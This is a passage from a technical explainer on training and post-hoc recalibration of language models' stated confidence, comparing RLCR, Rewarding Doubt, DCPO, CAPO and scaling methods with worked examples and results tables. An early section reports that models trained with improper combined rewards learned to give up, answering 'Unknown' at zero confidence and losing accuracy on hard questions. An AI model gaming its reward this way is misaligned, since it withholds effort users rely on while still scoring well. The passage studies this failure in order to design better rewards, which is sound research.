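However, RLCR rewards improvement less on questions the model usually gets wrong than on those it usually gets right. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Either improvement would add 0.10 if the reward were correctness alone.

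A logarithmic penalty is also proper, but adding it to correctness can make honest attempts a losing choice. The reward is then $1+\ln c$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, and an honest model expects

$$q+q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

At $q=0.5$ this is about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence still scores 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that an honest attempt scores better on average only when its chance of success is above about 0.648.

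They also give a general test for any such reward. Let a right answer at confidence $c$ earn $f(c)$ and a wrong one earn $g(c)$. If the reward is proper, the expected reward of an honest model rises with its chance of success at the rate $f(c)-g(c)$. Greater accuracy therefore raises the expected reward at every level only if a right answer never earns less than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. This condition is hardest to meet at zero confidence, where RLCR only just passes because both answers earn 0. If the squared penalty is doubled, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one 0, and an honest attempt has a positive expected reward only when its chance of success is above 0.5. Under the logarithmic penalty, the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

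Training experiments confirm that models can find this loophole. Tan and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 Instruct, on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs, so that some questions became much harder to answer. Accuracy by difficulty was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
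| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with the logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Models trained with the two rewards that fail the test lost the most accuracy, in relative terms, on hard questions, where giving up increases the reward most. On DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards drove accuracy to almost zero. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

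Models don't always exploit the loophole. Damani and colleagues also tried the logarithmic penalty. In an artificial task, the model saw at most five draws and had to guess the next one from five options. It stopped guessing, and its accuracy fell to 0, compared with 34.4% under RLCR. On HotpotQA, the same penalty lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. Tan and colleagues found that a weaker logarithmic penalty, which fails the test only for confidence below about 0.5%, did no visible harm.

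Passing the test doesn't guarantee good training either. One reward that Tan and colleagues designed to pass it reached only 33.1% accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% for rewarding correctness alone. RLCR was one to two percentage points less accurate than correctness alone on that dataset. The theory identifies which rewards give a model an incentive to answer wrongly, but a model trained on the others may still not reach the best solution.

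### Results of RLCR and Rewarding Doubt

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with 32 rollouts per question. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both relevant paragraphs, a third had one and a third had none. The model reasoned, answered, discussed what might be wrong with the answer and then stated its confidence. On the ordinary test questions, with both relevant paragraphs present, the results were:

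| Training and confidence score | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness alone, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Correctness alone, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

RLCR's reward does not compare answers with one another, yet the AUC of stated confidence rose from chance to 0.69. The first row is easy to beat, because nobody had trained that model to state confidence. Token probabilities ranked answers best, and they need no confidence training. A user who only wanted to send the least reliable fifth of answers to a human could have used them, but their ECE was 0.36, so they would not have suited a user with a threshold of 0.9.

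Token probabilities lost this lead on six other datasets, where their average AUC was 0.60, against 0.68 for RLCR, while RLCR's ECE rose to 0.21. In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems for training, token probabilities had an AUC of 0.52 and RLCR had 0.67. A separate classifier did better than both, at 0.78, with the same ECE as RLCR. RLCR also reached 0.78 when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples of discussing uncertainty, though this lowered its accuracy outside mathematics from 50.9% to 43.8%. Most of that loss came from the model putting numbers in the answer field, and adding one line to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

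The improvement in ranking was smaller with other models. On HotpotQA, RLCR's AUC was 0.58 for OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.51 after training on correctness alone, and 0.58 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.53. Confidence learned on one subject can also be poorly calibrated on another. In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found an ECE of 0.73 on factual questions after RLCR training on mathematics.

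*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic penalty to train only a model's confidence. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers a trivia question and then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward is $\ln c$ if the answer was right and $\ln(1-c)$ if it was wrong, where $c$ is the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1 and kept slightly away from both ends so that the logarithm stays finite. Because training treats the answer as fixed, the model can't learn to answer badly for a higher reward, but it also doesn't learn to answer better at this stage. RLCR trains both skills at once.

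On TriviaQA, the untrained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.346 and an AUC of 0.586. Agreement among repeated samples worked best of the methods that required no training, with an ECE of 0.113 and an AUC of 0.821, but it requires several answers to each question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that their training substantially improved calibration and the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data.

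### The constant-confidence objection

System A's perfect ECE is a sound objection to ECE, but it doesn't apply in the same way to the squared penalty. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Group the $N$ answers by stated confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $\bar a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

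$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures how far confidence lies from accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and it lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. For the ten-answer example:

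| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B: 0.99 if correct, 0.95 if wrong | 0.361 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.361 |
| B after rescaling: 0.95 if correct, 0.05 if wrong | 0.0025 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.0025 |

System A has perfect reliability but no resolution, so its score can't fall below 0.24. A system can score lower only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. System B separates them completely, but the scale of its confidence values cancels the whole benefit.

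Unlike AUC, resolution ignores whether right answers receive higher or lower confidence than wrong ones. If System B gave 0.05 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones, its resolution would still be 0.24, although its AUC would be 0. The reliability term would be 0.9025, so the squared penalty counts a reversed ranking as an error of scale.

Training on correctness alone gave a Brier score of 0.37, and RLCR gave 0.21. At an accuracy of 62.1%, giving every answer a confidence of 0.621 would score about 0.235, so a constant confidence could have achieved most of the improvement. The remaining improvement of about 0.025 required telling right answers from wrong ones.

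A proper penalty can even leave a model close to System A. Damani and colleagues tested a design similar to Rewarding Doubt, with a squared penalty instead of a logarithmic one. They started from a model already trained on correctness and trained only its discussion of uncertainty and its stated confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but its Brier score was 0.24 and its AUC 0.53, about what a constant confidence would give. The penalty rewarded giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, but the model mostly didn't learn to do so.

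### From good probabilities to a good ranking

Matching confidence to the true chance of success should also produce the best available ranking, but that ranking is usually imperfect. Take again the 100 answers of which half have an 80% chance of being right and half a 40% chance. On average, the better half contains 40 right and 10 wrong answers, and the other half contains 20 right and 30 wrong. That makes $60\times40=2400$ pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A model that states exactly 0.8 and 0.4 ranks the right answer higher in $40\times30=1200$ of them and ties in 1000. In the remaining 200 pairs, a wrong answer from the better half outranks a right one from the other half. The AUC is

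$$\frac{1200+\frac12\cdot1000}{2400}\approx0.71.$$

As in the earlier example with 80% and 60% answers, this is the most that the available information allows. The 200 reversed pairs are not mistakes in the confidence, because an answer with an 80% chance deserves more confidence than one with a 40% chance even when it turns out wrong. Correct answers should therefore not always outrank incorrect ones. In general, if $q$ and $q'$ are the chances of success of two randomly drawn answers and $\bar q$ is the average chance, the highest attainable AUC is

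$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max}=\frac12+\frac{\mathbb E\,|q-q'|}{4\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}.$$

In the example, the average gap is 0.2 and $\bar q$ is 0.6, which again gives 0.71. If every answer had a 60% chance of being right, the highest possible AUC would be 0.5. A low AUC can therefore mean that the model judges its answers badly or that the available information hardly distinguishes them.

The ceiling depends on what the model can work out. Damani and colleagues note that a model with limited information or computation can reasonably be unsure even about a finished answer. If the model checked its own work better, the ceiling would rise.

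Kotłowski, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier showed in 2011 that a model that nearly minimizes certain losses on single examples, such as a logistic loss that weights both classes equally, must also rank examples nearly as well as possible, as measured by AUC. Agarwal extended this in 2014 to a broad class of proper losses, including the squared penalty, without the equal weighting.

For the squared penalty the argument is short. Ranking two answers in the wrong order costs AUC in proportion to the gap between their true chances. If confidence reverses the order, that gap can't be larger than the two errors in confidence added together. With $\varepsilon$ for the amount by which the expected squared penalty exceeds its minimum, it follows that

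$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AUC}\le\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\bar q(1-\bar q)}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ reaches zero, the ranking is as good as it can be, and no comparison between answers was needed to get there.

The guarantee is weak unless the model's penalty is very close to the minimum. At 60% accuracy, a penalty 0.0001 above the minimum limits the loss of AUC to about 0.04, but a penalty 0.01 above it allows a loss of up to 0.42. With few marked answers, training can't estimate the true chances of being right closely enough to make the excess small enough for a strong guarantee.

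The two goals can also conflict when a model's capacity is limited. If training could produce only System A or the original System B, minimizing the squared penalty would select System A because its Brier score is lower, even though System B ranks the answers perfectly. If the model were flexible enough, training would produce the rescaled System B, and the goals would no longer conflict.

Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only reward confidence values that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three models before any confidence training, and fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. They prove that training's push towards or away from a confidence value is at most proportional to how often the model states it. Low values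 are rare, so training hardly reinforces them even where they would be right. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUC did not rise, because the model moved between a few high values without learning which answers should get them.

Their remedy is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. The target confidence for each response is the average of the response's mark and the model's success rate on the question. For incorrect responses, the model is trained only on the stated confidence, so that it doesn't learn to copy the reasoning. Wang, Luo and colleagues report that this stage improved calibration and AUC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

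## The case for treating order and scale as separate tasks

System B's fault, unlike System A's, is easy to fix after training, because anyone with some graded answers can correct its scale. Some researchers therefore want to train models only to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones, and then fit a simple function to set the probabilities. Others train for both order and scale but use a separate reward for each.

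### Ranking first, probabilities afterwards

In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012), Menon, Jiang and colleagues proposed a two-step approach for problems such as predicting ad clicks. They first trained a model to rank positive cases above negative ones, then fitted an increasing function to convert its scores into probabilities.

They also proved that the approach can recover the true probabilities. Let $\eta$ be the true chance that a case is positive. No ranking has a higher AUC than the ranking by $\eta$, so an ideal ranker's score is $s=c(\eta)$ for some strictly increasing function $c$. If the score is also calibrated, a share $\alpha$ of the cases with score $\alpha$ is positive. These cases all have $\eta=c^{-1}(\alpha)$, so a share $c^{-1}(\alpha)$ of them is positive. Hence $\alpha=c^{-1}(\alpha)$ for every score $\alpha$, and $s=\eta$.

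In the earlier example of 100 answers, half have an 80% chance of being right and half have a 40% chance. A model that scores the first half 7 and the second half 3 ranks the answers as well as possible, although neither score is a probability. Measuring the share of right answers at each score then gives about 80% for a score of 7 and 40% for a score of 3.

The second step can also fit any increasing curve relating the score to probability. Logistic regression assumes one particular S-shaped curve, so its probabilities are biased if the real curve has another shape. However, the proof applies only to a model that can produce the ideal ranking. Menon and colleagues note that, for a more limited model, the best ranker and the best estimator of probabilities may differ.

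The first step doesn't require a ranking loss. Menon and colleagues also considered logistic regression followed by a fitted function, because logistic regression already ranks well. Agarwal's result implies that training with the squared penalty also produces good rankings, so a team could train with RLCR and still refit the scale later.

### Three ways to fit the probabilities

Temperature scaling adjusts a single number. A model choosing among several options computes a raw score, or logit, $z_k$ for each, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same positive number $\tau$:

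$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

With logits of 8, 4, 0 and 0, the first option has a probability of 98% at $\tau=1$ and 61% at $\tau=4$. To choose $\tau$, one tries different values on questions with known answers and keeps the one with the lowest calibration error. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found values of 4.1 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for Gemma 3 27B, so both models were far too confident before this adjustment.

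Temperature scaling never changes which option comes first within a question. It also preserves the order of answers across questions when each has two options, but it may not when there are more. Suppose a model gives one question's options 60%, 40% and almost nothing for the other two, and gives another's 64%, 12%, 12% and 12%. At $\tau=2$, the top answers fall to about 55% and 43%, so the second question's answer drops below the first's. *Causal Evidence* treats the AUC as unaffected by temperature scaling. Yet its rank correlations between token probabilities and stated confidence moved from 0.17–0.47 to 0.23–0.51 after scaling, which could not happen if every answer had kept its rank.

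Platt scaling works on one confidence score at a time. It converts the score $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, multiplies by a slope $w$, adds a shift $b$ and converts the result back to a probability:

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(w\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b)\big)}.$$

Logistic regression on the marked answers fits $w$ and $b$. A positive $w$ strictly preserves the order of the confidence scores, but a negative $w$ reverses it, which can happen if wrong answers had higher confidence than correct ones.

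System B from the ten-answer example needs the shift. The log-odds of its two scores, 0.95 and 0.99, are 2.94 and 4.60. Dividing these by any positive number leaves both above zero, so every wrong answer would still have a confidence above 50%. With $w=3.57$ and $b=-13.45$, Platt scaling maps the scores to 0.05 and 0.95, as in the rescaled version of System B. Logistic regression on these ten answers would push the confidences further, towards 0 and 1, because the slope can grow without limit when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

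Isotonic regression doesn't assume a curve at all. With the marked answers sorted by score and $y_i$ the mark of answer $i$, it finds the probabilities $\tilde s_i$ that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\tilde s_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde s_1\le\tilde s_2\le\dots\le\tilde s_n.$$

The usual algorithm, called pool adjacent violators, has three steps:

1. Give each answer its own mark, 0 or 1, as a provisional probability. Answers with the same score get the average of their marks.
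2. Wherever a probability is higher than the next one up the list, replace both by their average, weighted by the number of answers.
3. Repeat until the probabilities never fall as the score rises.

Suppose five answers have scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and marks of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third marks are out of order, so isotonic regression gives both answers 0.5, and the new scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression never reverses two answers, but here it creates two ties. With ties counted as half, the AUC on these answers rises from 0.83 to 0.92. On new answers, merging scores can also erase correct distinctions. Menon and colleagues break ties among the marked examples using the original scores, and they draw straight lines between the fitted points, which separates most new examples.

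For System B, the four answers at 0.95 have an average mark of 0 and the six at 0.99 have an average of 1. These averages already rise with the score, so isotonic regression maps 0.95 to 0 and 0.99 to 1. ECE and the Brier score both fall to 0, and the AUC stays at 1.

Ten answers are far too few to trust such a result on new questions, because four mistakes don't prove that an answer at 0.95 is always wrong. Menon and colleagues describe the same danger at the top of the scale. If the highest-scoring marked example is positive, isotonic regression assigns a probability of 100% to every new example with at least that score.

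### Good percentages from a weak ranking

With more data, isotonic regression can remove most of the calibration error in stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, four models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then rated their confidence in each answer on a ten-class scale, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The researchers fitted isotonic regression on another 1,000 questions from the same dataset. They report that the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032, although their detailed results give an even lower value for GPT-4o.

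| Model | Stated: ECE before | Stated: ECE after isotonic regression | Stated: AUC | Token probability: ECE after temperature scaling | Token probability: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.546 | 0.037 | 0.746 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.533 | 0.033 | 0.631 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.604 | 0.079 | 0.703 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.559 | 0.107 | 0.681 |

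A thousand marked answers were enough to correct the scale, which supports the view that training should focus on the order. But the corrected percentages ranked answers only slightly better than chance. For all four models, stated confidence ended with a lower ECE than token probabilities but also a lower AUC, so choosing between the two scores by ECE would have meant picking the one that was worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

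Coarse stated confidence makes this problem worse, because no function of a score can separate answers that share it. Suppose a model states 95% for 80 answers, of which 56 are right, and 85% for another 20, of which 8 are right. Recalibration correctly changes these values to 70% and 40%, but the 24 wrong answers in the larger group still have the same confidence as the 56 right ones, and the AUC stays at 0.60. A user who needs 90% certainty can't accept any answer, even if closer inspection would show that half of them are nearly certain. The original scores don't help either, because they have the same ties.

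Supporters of separating the tasks can accept this objection. It shows that the order has to be good before anyone fits probabilities to it, and it is a reason to use finer scores, such as token probabilities, rather than a few stated values.

### When the questions change

Recalibration needs marked answers to questions like those the model will face in use. Suppose that answers with 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time on the marked questions, so the fitted function lowers 90% to 60%. On a new subject, answers with 90% confidence are right 95% of the time. The original confidence was five points too low, and the recalibrated confidence is 35 points too low. A hospital that sends the least confident fifth of answers to doctors would still send the same ones, because recalibration hasn't changed the order. But a user who accepts only answers above a fixed threshold, such as 80%,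 would reject many good answers.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, measured how well Platt scaling carries over from one benchmark to another. They used five open models and three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice examinations), SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). One of their confidence scores came from the wording of an answer, such as "probably" or "I believe", as three of the same five models judged it. They fitted the scaling on 30% of one benchmark and applied it to the held-out 70% of each. GPT-OSS-20B, also one of the five, then rewrote the answers to express the new confidence, and the three judges rated them again. ECE fell by:

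| Scaling fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 38.1% | 20.7% | 12.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 21.9% | 43.4% | 35.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 21.9% | 47.2% | 39.6% |

Yeh and colleagues repeated the test with token probabilities and with agreement among repeated samples. ECE fell on average in every combination. But in 13 of the 18 tests on a different benchmark, it fell by less than with scaling fitted on that benchmark itself. The exceptions arose when the benchmark's own confidence errors were too small to indicate a clear correction, and scaling fitted elsewhere made a larger correction in the same direction. Scaling fitted on one benchmark helps on another when the model errs in the same direction on both, so this evidence doesn't extend to the hypothetical new subject above, where the errors differ in direction. The rewriting step also adds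 errors, so these figures don't measure the effect of scaling alone.

Training a model to state probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, since RLCR's ECE also rose on questions unlike those in its training. A fitted function is at least easy to replace, since Platt scaling fits only two numbers and leaves the model unchanged. Marking the answers is harder, and in medicine it takes experts' time. Without marked answers from the new conditions, nobody can tell that the old function has stopped working.

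### Separate rewards during training

A user who has no answers marked right or wrong needs a model whose stated confidence is already reliable. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore train answering and confidence together but with separate rewards, using a method called DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization). They argue that methods with a combined reward, such as RLCR, make the two aims conflict.

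Their argument concerns gradients, the directions in which a small change to the model's weights improves each aim fastest. Let $R$ be a response's mark, $\phi$ its confidence, $c$ the average confidence and $\ell$ the calibration penalty, which rises with $c$ when the model is overconfident. Ma and colleagues derive

$$\langle\nabla J_{\text{accuracy}},\nabla J_{\text{calibration}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

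The left side measures how much the two directions agree. If correct responses tend to have higher confidence, the covariance is positive. For an overconfident model, the whole expression is then negative, so the directions conflict.

For example, a model might be right 60% of the time, with a confidence of 0.9 in its right responses and 0.8 in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is then 0.86, which is 26 points too high. If training raises the share of right responses to 70%, average confidence rises to 0.87, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks to 17 points. The conflict comes from measuring the new confidence against the old accuracy of 60%, which makes the gap appear to grow to 27 points.

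The proof accounts for only the first of these effects. Its penalty compares confidence with the model's accuracy, but its gradient omits the change in accuracy. Including that change removes the conflict for a squared penalty on the gap, because moving probability from wrong to right responses raises accuracy at least as fast as it raises average confidence. The proof also doesn't describe RLCR, which compares each response's confidence with that response's mark. In the example, RLCR's penalty is 0.01 for a right response and 0.64 for a wrong one, so it too favors right responses.

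There is a better argument for separate rewards. Under RLCR, a correct response with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and an equally correct one with 40% confidence earns 0.64. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the reasoning in the second response receives less credit because of the number at the end. DCPO prevents this as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
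2. The reasoning and answer earn 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The confidence earns more the closer it is to a target halfway between the response's own mark and the share of correct responses in its group.
4. The algorithm computes a separate advantage from each reward and applies it only to the tokens that earned it.

Averaging each response's mark (1 if correct, 0 if not) with the group's accuracy makes the confidence target less noisy. If six of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.875 for the correct ones and 0.375 for the others. But the confidence reward is the negative absolute difference from this target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. In this example, a model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones would do best by stating 0.875, although only 75% are right. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to correct probabilities,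 but their proof assumes a proper scoring rule.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with eight rollouts per question. Averaged over five benchmarks of competition-style problems, the results were:

| Training and confidence score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| GRPO, separate classifier | 60.4% | 0.271 |
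| RLCR, stated confidence | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO, stated confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate optimization | 57.3% | 0.258 |

The last two rows are the most direct evidence for separation, which improved accuracy by 3.5 points and halved the ECE. The comparison with RLCR is less clear. RLCR was about four points less accurate than GRPO when GRPO gave only an answer, but less than one point behind when GRPO also had to state its confidence. Much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from asking for a confidence number, which GRPO had not been trained to give.

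DCPO also ranked answers better, with an AUC of 0.914 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition compared with 0.823 for RLCR, though the competition has only 30 problems. According to the lay summary of *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* on the ICML site, the method also reduced overconfidence in code generation. But separate rewards don't guarantee a good ranking, as Damani and colleagues found when they trained only the confidence of a model that had already learned to answer.

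None of the baselines in Ma and colleagues' study applied Platt scaling or isotonic regression to GRPO's token probabilities, which already ranked answers usefully, with an AUC of 0.749. The researchers base their conclusion that calibration after training isn't enough on a separate classifier, which had an ECE of 0.271 and an AUC of only 0.575. That classifier learned to predict how often the model solved each question, and its output replaced the existing confidence score instead of rescaling it.

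## Does training on correctness alone spoil the ranking?

Fitting probabilities after training works only if training leaves a usable ranking. Wang and colleagues argue that training on correctness alone damages this ranking. In their experiments with GRPO, accuracy rose while perplexity became steadily worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. They explain this with a theorem and propose Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), which replaces GRPO's advantages. Their results support the method better than the explanation. Other studies, which mostly used other confidence scores, have found that GRPO can leave the ranking unchanged or improve it.

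### GRPO as a ranking loss

Let $s_i$ be the average log-probability per token of rollout $i$. This is minus the logarithm of its perplexity, so a higher $s_i$ means higher confidence. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO changes the model's weights in the direction

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla s_i,$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average mark. Subtracting the average amounts to comparing each rollout with all the others, which becomes visible when the sum runs over pairs:

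$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla s_i=\frac1G\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)(\nabla s_i-\nabla s_j).$$

Two rollouts with the same mark contribute nothing, because $R_i-R_j=0$. Each pair of a correct rollout $c$ and an incorrect rollout $w$ contributes $\nabla(s_c-s_w)$, which raises confidence in $c$ relative to $w$. GRPO therefore performs gradient descent on the pairwise ranking loss $\phi(t)=-t$, where $t=s_c-s_w$.

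The match holds for small updates, before GRPO's limit on step size takes effect. It also depends on dividing each response's log-probability by its length. Dr. GRPO drops that division, so its gap is between total log-probabilities, not perplexities.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DisCO*, had already derived this connection between GRPO and training for AUC, but used it to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues ask what the connection means for confidence. If every update widens the gap between correct and incorrect answers, it seems odd that the ranking should get worse.

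### What the theorem rules out

The loss $\phi(t)=-t$ depends only on the average gap in score between correct and incorrect answers, whereas AUC is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Suppose one correct answer has an average log-probability of −0.3 and two incorrect ones have −0.2 and −2. The gaps are −0.1 and 1.7, so the average gap is 0.8 and the AUC is 0.5. If training pushes the less likely incorrect answer down to −4, the average gap grows to 1.8, which lowers the loss, but the AUC stays at 0.5 because the other incorrect answer still scores higher than the correct one.

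Training can't use AUC directly, because a small change in the scores usually leaves every pair in the same order and so gives no direction for improvement. Researchers train on a smoother substitute, or surrogate, instead. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, call a surrogate consistent if driving it to its lowest possible value also drives AUC to its highest. With $L_\phi(f)$ for the average surrogate loss of a scoring function $f$, every sequence of scoring functions $f_1,f_2,\dots$ must satisfy

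$$L_\phi(f_n)\to\inf_f L_\phi(f)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{AUC}(f_n)\to\sup_f\mathrm{AUC}(f).$$

Some reasonable-looking losses fail this test. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-t)$, for example, penalizes any pair whose gap is below 1. If three equally common kinds of answer have a 40%, 50% and 70% chance of being right, the hinge loss is lowest when the 40% and 50% answers share a score and the 70% answers score one point higher, but the best AUC requires three different scores. Gao and Zhou show that this problem does not arise if every answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

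The linear loss fails for a different reason. Multiplying every score by 10 makes the average gap 10 times as large but leaves the order and the AUC unchanged. If that gap is positive, training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely without correcting the order of any pair. Wang and colleagues extend the argument to every method whose advantages depend only on the marks.

Gao and Zhou prove that a surrogate loss is consistent if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The linear loss, $-t$, has all four properties, but their proof does not cover it. The proof assumes that some scoring function attains the lowest possible loss, and the linear loss has no lowest value.

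This failure depends on scores that can move without limit. Average log-probabilities can't rise above 0, but those of incorrect answers can keep falling, as in the example above. If the scores also had a lower limit, and every answer were certain to be right or wrong, the linear loss would be lowest when the ranking was perfect, with all correct answers at the top of the range and all incorrect ones at the bottom. The theorem therefore shows that GRPO isn't guaranteed to improve AUC, but it doesn't prove that GRPO must make AUC worse.

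Wang and colleagues propose a separate cause for the actual fall. They say GRPO overfits easy samples and sharpens the model's output distribution, so perplexity falls for correct and incorrect answers alike. Ma and colleagues measured such sharpening when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

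The ranking gets worse only if incorrect answers gain more log-probability than some correct ones. Sharpening alone doesn't explain this, because if all log-probabilities rose by the same amount, every pair of answers would keep its order. An incorrect answer could gain more when it shares most of its reasoning with common correct answers, because training makes the shared steps more likely. Wang and colleagues don't track the perplexity of correct and incorrect answers separately, which would test this directly.

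### How CAPO changes the advantages

CAPO replaces the linear loss with a logistic one,

$$\phi_\tau(t)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-t/\tau}\big),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the loss flattens out as the gap grows. This loss can't fall below zero, and it is consistent. For a pair in the right order with a wide gap, there is little left to gain. For a pair in the wrong order, the slope stays steep.

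The advantages follow from the slope. With $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and leaving out a constant factor, a correct rollout $i$ receives

$$\tilde A_i=\sum_{j:\,R_j=0}\sigma\!\Big(-\frac{s_i-s_j}{\tau}\Big),$$

and an incorrect rollout $i$ receives

$$\tilde A_i=-\sum_{j:\,R_j=1}\sigma\!\Big(-\frac{s_j-s_i}{\tau}\Big).$$

Each term is the weight of one pair. The weight is 0.5 when the two confidences are equal, closer to 0 when the correct answer has clearly higher confidence, and closer to 1 when the incorrect answer does.

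Take a group of four rollouts. The correct ones have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.9, and the incorrect ones have −0.4 and −1.2. Of the four pairs, only the correct answer at −0.9 and the incorrect one at −0.4 are in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. At $\tau=1$, the pair weights are:

| Pair | Gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct −0.3, incorrect −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.48 |
| Correct −0.3, incorrect −1.2 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
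| Correct −0.9, incorrect −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| Correct −0.9, incorrect −1.2 | 0.3 | 0.43 |

Adding up the weights for each rollout gives its advantage:

| Rollout | Perplexity | GRPO advantage | CAPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, −0.3 | 1.35 | +0.5 | +0.76 |
| Correct, −0.9 | 2.46 | +0.5 | +1.05 |
| Incorrect, −0.4 | 1.49 | −0.5 | −1.10 |
| Incorrect, −1.2 | 3.32 | −0.5 | −0.71 |

CAPO assigns the largest advantages, in magnitude, to the two rollouts ranked in the wrong order, raising the probability of the low-confidence correct answer and lowering that of the high-confidence incorrect one. The relative sizes of the advantages matter more than their overall scale, because the learning rate also scales the updates.

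The change is moderate in practice. If a model's perplexities lie between 1.05 and 2.5, its average log-probabilities differ by at most about 0.87. At a temperature of 0.5, pair weights stay between 0.15 and 0.85, so every pair still contributes to CAPO's training.

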